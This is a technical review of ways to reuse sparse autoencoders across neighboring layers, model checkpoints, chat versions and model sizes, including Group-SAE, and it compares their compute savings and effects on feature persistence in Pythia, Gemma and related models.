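Frequently active features could change substantially despite the low learning rate. Ghilardi and colleagues used Adam, an optimizer that typically changes each weight by about the learning rate at each step. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens takes about 24,000 steps, so a weight pushed steadily in one direction could move by about 0.24. A typical entry in a 768-dimensional direction of length one is only about 0.04. The frequently active features that stayed put therefore probably received no consistent push from the loss. That would happen if they were right for the new layer, or if they were imperfect but no small change improved them.

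Some evidence suggests that starting weights can have a lasting effect. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs for GPT-2 from features pooled across several trained SAEs, then tuned them briefly. After this tuning, SAEs that started with the most reproducible features recovered nearly normal reconstruction, while those that started with the least reproducible ones remained much worse. Ghosh and colleagues show three pairs of matched features from their 5-million-token and 500-million-token SAEs, and two of the pairs have identical indices. This is very unlikely by chance in a dictionary of thousands of features, which suggests that both runs began with the same random weights and that those weights still influenced the position of some features after training.

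### What other SAEs show about neighboring layers

SAEs trained separately on each layer provide a better test of persistence because they don't inherit features from one another. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) compared such SAEs for GPT-2 small on 10 million tokens. It counted a feature as passed through if its activations correlated at 0.95 or higher with those of a feature in the next layer. Some features lasted for many layers, including one for panic and anxiety that the paper followed from layer 0 to layer 5. But more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and in later layers the share rose to 80 percent.

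This seems to leave plenty of layer-specific features for a transferred SAE to miss. But part of the turnover may come from differences between training runs. Lim and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.90 between stable features and their matches in an SAE trained with another seed on the same layer of Pythia-70M, so more than half of those pairs would fail the 0.95 test even though the layer hadn't changed. Balcells and colleagues looked for the vanished features in the part of the next layer that its SAE failed to reconstruct. They found no sign of them, which suggests at least some of the turnover is real. They think these features may have split or merged with others.

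Other results suggest that features persist. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Balagansky and colleagues, which found that most residual-stream features change relatively little across layers. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that features with a match in the next layer were mostly stable. Stable features also carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and next-token prediction, and were 4.5 times as likely as unstable ones to appear among features with perfect interpretability scores. This could explain why feature transfer is most visible in interpretable features, since those may be the features that an SAE trained from scratch on the next layer would also find.

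Lawson and colleagues trained a single SAE on the residual stream of every layer. Individual features were often active at several layers across 10 million tokens, but often at only one layer on any given token. The variance in where a feature was active was about a hundred times greater across tokens than within a single token. One direction can therefore be useful at several layers without staying active as a token passes through them. Activity was more spread across layers in larger models, which fits the expectation that transfer works better in them.

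These single-token results don't rule out persistence either. The SAE could keep only 32 features active at each layer, so a feature could drop out because others had become stronger, even if its information remained in the residual stream. The dictionary was also 64 times as wide as the residual stream, so it could hold separate versions of a feature for different layers. Feature 949 activates on similar text at three layers, but one hand-picked example can't show how common such features are.

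### A test for missing features

The most direct test would look for features that a layer reliably has and its neighbor lacks. For forward transfer into layer 7, one would train several SAEs from scratch on each of layers 6 and 7, using different seeds. The targets would be features that appear in nearly every layer 7 SAE but have no close match in any layer 6 SAE. One would then count how many targets appear in the transferred SAE and in another from-scratch layer 7 SAE, held out when choosing the targets. If the held-out SAE contained 90 percent of the targets and the transferred SAE contained 40 percent, inertia would be the likely explanation. Similar counts would mean that transfer had not prevented the SAE from learning the features layer 7 adds.

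The released SAEs allow a rough version of this test, with one from-scratch SAE per layer. For layer 7, one could take the from-scratch features that have no match at layer 6 and count how many appear in the forward copy after 100 million and 500 million tokens. A rising count would show that fine-tuning was still learning features specific to layer 7. A low count would be harder to interpret, because some of the missing features might not reappear in a second from-scratch run either.

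## Other ways to reuse SAEs or train fewer of them

Besides copying from an adjacent layer, researchers have initialized SAEs with weights from SAEs trained on an earlier version of the same model or on a smaller model in the same family. Group-SAE instead trains one SAE for several layers. Some of these experiments include comparisons that the layer-wise transfer paper lacks, which help in judging how much compute copying weights saves.

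### Versions of the same model

Developers usually make a chat model by training a base model further on conversations and instructions. Both versions have the same layers and dimensions, so an SAE trained on the base model can be applied to the chat model without any changes. On Mistral-7B, fine-tuning a base-model SAE on 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations gave an SAE about as good as one trained from scratch on 800 million. The fine-tuning used 1/160 as many tokens but a tenth as many steps, because its batches were much smaller.

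SAEs trained on a base model don't always work on its chat version. They failed on the chat version of the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose weights are unusually far from the base model's. Transfer worked better on its successor, Gemma-2-2B. Farrell, Lau and Conmy, in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), found that a base-model SAE added 0.863 to the base model's loss and 0.886 to the chat model's. Both increases are large, so the SAE's reconstructions were already imperfect on the base model, and switching to the chat model increased the loss only slightly more.

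In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text over several passes instead of writing left to right. They trained SAEs with identical settings on six layers of the base model and the same six layers of its instruction-tuned version, then inserted both sets into the tuned model. At five of the layers, the base SAEs worked almost as well as those trained on the tuned model, without any fine-tuning. At layer 27, the deepest, the base SAE raised the loss more, and much more on text the tuned model had written. Layer-wise transfer also worked less well near the end of the network.

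SAE-Track, the method in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, trains a chain of SAEs on one layer at successive checkpoints of the language model's training. The first SAE starts from random weights, and each later one starts from the weights of the SAE before it. The justification resembles the one for adjacent layers. A single training step moves an activation vector by at most about ηLG, where η is the learning rate, G is a limit on the size of the gradient, and L is a limit on how strongly the weights affect the activations. But later checkpoints are 5,000 steps apart, so the single-step bound does little to guarantee that their activations are close.

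In an example on Pythia-410M, the first SAE took 300 million tokens to train, the next four took 5 million each, and the rest took 15 million each. The published schedule lists 57 checkpoints, for a total of about 1.1 billion tokens. Training every SAE on 300 million tokens would take 17.1 billion, so the chain uses about 94 percent fewer tokens.

Errors did not visibly build up along the chain. The last SAE resembled one trained normally on the finished model in loss, explained variance (the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reconstructs) and L0. In the paper's plot of the two training runs, the copied SAE converged much faster. These results make a chain of copies through a model's layers more plausible, although adjacent layers may differ more than nearby checkpoints do.

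The SAE-Track paper also considers the inertia problem, that features learned early could fill the dictionary and leave no room for new ones. When the chain was run backward from the final checkpoint as a check, features seemed to form in the same way. This is only mildly reassuring, because one of the paper's measures tracks how similar the model's own activations become on the tokens that most activate a feature at the end of training. The SAE only selects those tokens, so reversing the chain might change this measure little even if inertia were a problem.

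### From a smaller model to a larger one

Chen and colleagues transfer SAEs between models of different sizes. The residual streams have different dimensions, so the weights can't simply be copied. The team first runs both models on the same text and fits two affine maps, each a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector. If x_S is a vector from the small model and x_L is the corresponding vector from the large one, then

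x_S ≈ P x_L + p

x_L ≈ Q x_S + q.

The fitting minimizes the squared error of both maps, with an added penalty if one fails to undo the other. To use the small model's SAE on the large model, one maps the large model's vector down, applies the SAE, and maps the result back up:

f = σ(E(P x_L + p) + a)

x̂_L = Q(Df + b) + q.

Multiplying this out gives an ordinary SAE for the large model, with the weights

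E′ = EP, a′ = Ep + a, D′ = QD, b′ = Qb + q.

Layer-wise transfer is the special case where both maps leave every vector unchanged (P and Q are identity matrices, and p and q are zero). Multiplying by the ratio of the two layers' average vector lengths would correct the difference in scale. A full affine map could also capture any part of the layer's update that is linear in the token's own vector, but not what attention brings in from other tokens. Chen and colleagues estimate that fitting the maps takes 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs (single arithmetic operations), about 1 percent of the compute for a full SAE training run on Pythia-160M.

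They moved an SAE from layer 3 of Pythia-70M to layer 4 of Pythia-160M. Before any further training, it left 52 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 17 percent on its original model. Part of the reason is that Pythia-70M's residual stream has 512 dimensions and Pythia-160M's has 768, so the transferred features can only detect and write directions within a 512-dimensional subspace.

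With further training, the transferred SAE reached about 90 percent explained variance using 30 to 50 percent fewer FLOPs than an SAE trained from random weights, even counting the FLOPs used to fit the maps.

This comparison is stronger evidence for reusing weights than the layer-wise savings are, because both SAEs could stop training as soon as they reached the same quality. Early stopping was therefore available to the from-scratch SAE too, and the remaining difference comes from the starting weights.

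If the dominant direction that Delisle and Tan found at Pythia-160M's middle layer is as strong at layer 4, an SAE could pass the 90 percent threshold while reconstructing little else. The head start may also shrink with longer training. In the curves that Chen and colleagues fitted, the loss falls with compute C as C^−0.16 when training starts from random weights and as C^−0.14 when it starts from the transferred SAE. They call the fit approximate. It also leaves out the error that no amount of training would remove, and this omission alone could make the transferred SAE's curve look flatter.

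The saving also depends on already having the small model's SAE. Training it takes about 8.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, two-thirds of a full run on Pythia-160M, so it makes little sense to train it only as a starting point. With small dictionaries, the maps alone can take more compute than the transfer saves.

The transferred SAEs ended up with more dead features, ones that never activate, because they inherited the original SAE's. Layer-wise transfer probably has the same side effect, since an SAE copied from a neighboring layer would start with that SAE's dead features. Fine-tuning may not revive them without a loss term designed to do so.

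### One SAE for several layers

In Group-SAE, Ghilardi and colleagues sort a model's layers into groups of similar neighbors and train one SAE per group, without copying weights. For each training token, they pick one of the group's layers at random and use its activation, so each group's SAE is trained on 1 billion activations in total, the same number as an SAE for a single layer.

Ghilardi and colleagues group layers by the angular distance that Gromov and colleagues used, averaged over 10 million tokens. Every layer starts as its own group. At each step, the method merges the two closest groups, where the distance between two groups is the largest distance between a layer in one and a layer in the other. To decide when to stop, Ghilardi and colleagues take the largest distance within each group and average it over all groups. They use the smallest number of groups that keeps this average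 below 0.2, because reconstruction got worse more quickly above that value.

For Pythia-160M, this gives six groups of layers: 0–1, 2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8, and 9–10. Layer 11 is left out because its reconstruction errors followed a different pattern, so it needs its own SAE.

Working backward from the published averages gives distances of about 0.19 to 0.25 between the neighboring layers in the five pairs, or angles of roughly 34 to 45 degrees. That is a considerable difference for layers that share an SAE, and the distance between layers 7 and 8 is above the threshold. The average stays below 0.2 only because layer 2, which is alone in its group, counts as zero.

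Grouping layers reduced quality only slightly. It left about 1.5 percentage points more of the variance unexplained than one SAE per layer did, in all three models tested. Inserting the grouped SAEs raised the language model's loss by about 6 percent, roughly 0.6 percentage points more than inserting SAEs trained on single layers. Interpretability differed only marginally in an automated test where a language model described features and then predicted where they would activate.

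Ghilardi and colleagues also compared methods at equal compute, which they didn't do for layer-wise transfer. In all three models, giving each layer its own smaller SAE was worse on both measures than sharing SAEs across groups of layers. On Pythia-160M, the smaller SAEs raised the loss by 7.4 percent, while the group SAEs raised it by 6.0 percent. Evenly spaced groups raised it by only 5.4 percent on that model, although they reconstructed the activations slightly less well. The advantage there came more from sharing SAEs than from the clustering. The comparison doesn't include full-size SAEs trained on fewer tokens. Twelve of them, trained on 500 million tokens each, would take about as much compute as six group SAEs.

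### The two methods on one cost scale

*Group-SAE* gives a cost formula that covers running the language model as well as training the SAEs:

total cost = A + N × T.

Training N SAEs takes A + NT FLOPs in total, where A is the compute for running the model once to collect activations for all layers and T is the compute for training one SAE. For Pythia-160M, the published totals are 1.34 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs for 12 SAEs and 0.77 × 10¹⁸ for six. The difference is the compute for training six SAEs, so T is about 0.095 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs and A is about 0.20 × 10¹⁸.

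The alternating recipe with 100 million tokens of fine-tuning takes as much training as 6.6 full SAEs. Its total is 0.20 + 6.6 × 0.095, or about 0.83, so the saving falls from 45 percent to 38. With 500 million tokens, it falls from 25 percent to 21.

The published savings for Group-SAE also need a correction. They match a calculation that counts every layer in the baseline but omits the last layer's separate SAE from the grouped total. The table includes that SAE and applies the layer-wise estimate to all three models.

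| Model | Layers | Groups | Group-SAE, published | Group-SAE with the last layer's SAE | Layer-wise transfer, 10% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 6 | 42.5% | 35% | 38% |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 9 | 53.3% | 50% | 38% |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 6 | 53.7% | 48% | 39% |

The last two columns are estimates for SAEs with an expansion factor of 16. The transfer experiments used a factor of 8, so training the SAEs takes less compute and running the model accounts for a larger share of the total. The saving from layer-wise transfer on Pythia-160M would then be about 33 percent.

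On the smallest model, the two methods save about the same amount. On the larger two, Group-SAE saves more because its groups can contain three or four layers, while the alternating recipe always trains half the SAEs from scratch. Copying each from-scratch SAE to the layers on either side would save about 51 percent on Pythia-160M by the same estimate.

These figures compare only the compute each method uses. They don't show which method gives better SAEs for the same compute, because the two papers used different SAE designs, dictionary sizes and quality measures.

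### What is left to interpret

The two methods also differ in how many features need labels. With 12,288 features per SAE, layer-wise transfer on Pythia-160M leaves about 147,000 features to label, as many as training from scratch, while Group-SAE leaves about 86,000. A transferred feature might be able to keep the label of the feature it was initialized from, but only after a check that fine-tuning didn't change its meaning.

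Group-SAE has fewer features partly because it makes fewer distinctions. A feature in the SAE for layers 3 and 4 has the same directions at both layers, so it can't represent a concept whose direction changes between them. Ghilardi and colleagues found that features usually peaked at one layer but were also active at nearby ones, and that their activity was spread more evenly across layers in larger models. A group's dictionary therefore has to hold some features that matter mainly at one of its layers, even though it is no larger than a dictionary for a single layer.

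Separate SAEs with matching features would be more useful for tracing how features develop from layer to layer. Layer-wise transfer provides these without extra computation, as long as the features don't match merely because they changed little from their starting point. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) instead trains each layer's features to predict those of the next. This makes the links between layers part of the training objective, but training takes about 1.5 times as long as it does for ordinary SAEs.

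### What large SAE releases do

Google DeepMind reused SAEs in Gemma Scope 2, its collection for the Gemma 3 models (270 million to 27 billion parameters). It started the SAEs for every chat model from those of the corresponding base model and fine-tuned them on conversations. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report in *Gemma Scope 2* that the SAEs converged faster, but they don't say by how much. The ordinary base-model SAEs start from random weights at every layer, not from a neighboring layer's SAE.

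McDougall and colleagues also used single-layer SAEs as starting points for larger networks that cover several layers at once. Simply joining the SAEs produced redundancy, because SAEs from different layers contained features for nearly the same concept. The team fixed this by going through the layers in order and skipping features that closely matched ones already chosen. Since these SAEs had not inherited features from one another, the duplicates are evidence that some features persist across layers. The team doesn't report how many duplicates they found.

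After training, the features of one such network still pointed in directions fairly similar to their starting ones. Chen and colleagues saw the same in their transferred SAEs. Both teams take this as a sign that the starting features were already close to what the network needed. But it could also be that features tend to stay near where they start, and measuring how far they moved can't distinguish between these explanations.

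*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, covers seven models with up to 35 billion parameters. The team trained a separate SAE for every layer at two sparsity settings, for a total of 544 SAEs across 272 layers. The training description doesn't mention starting any of them from an adjacent layer's SAE, although a release this large would benefit a lot if the savings held up. No test of layer-wise transfer on a model larger than Pythia-160M has turned up.
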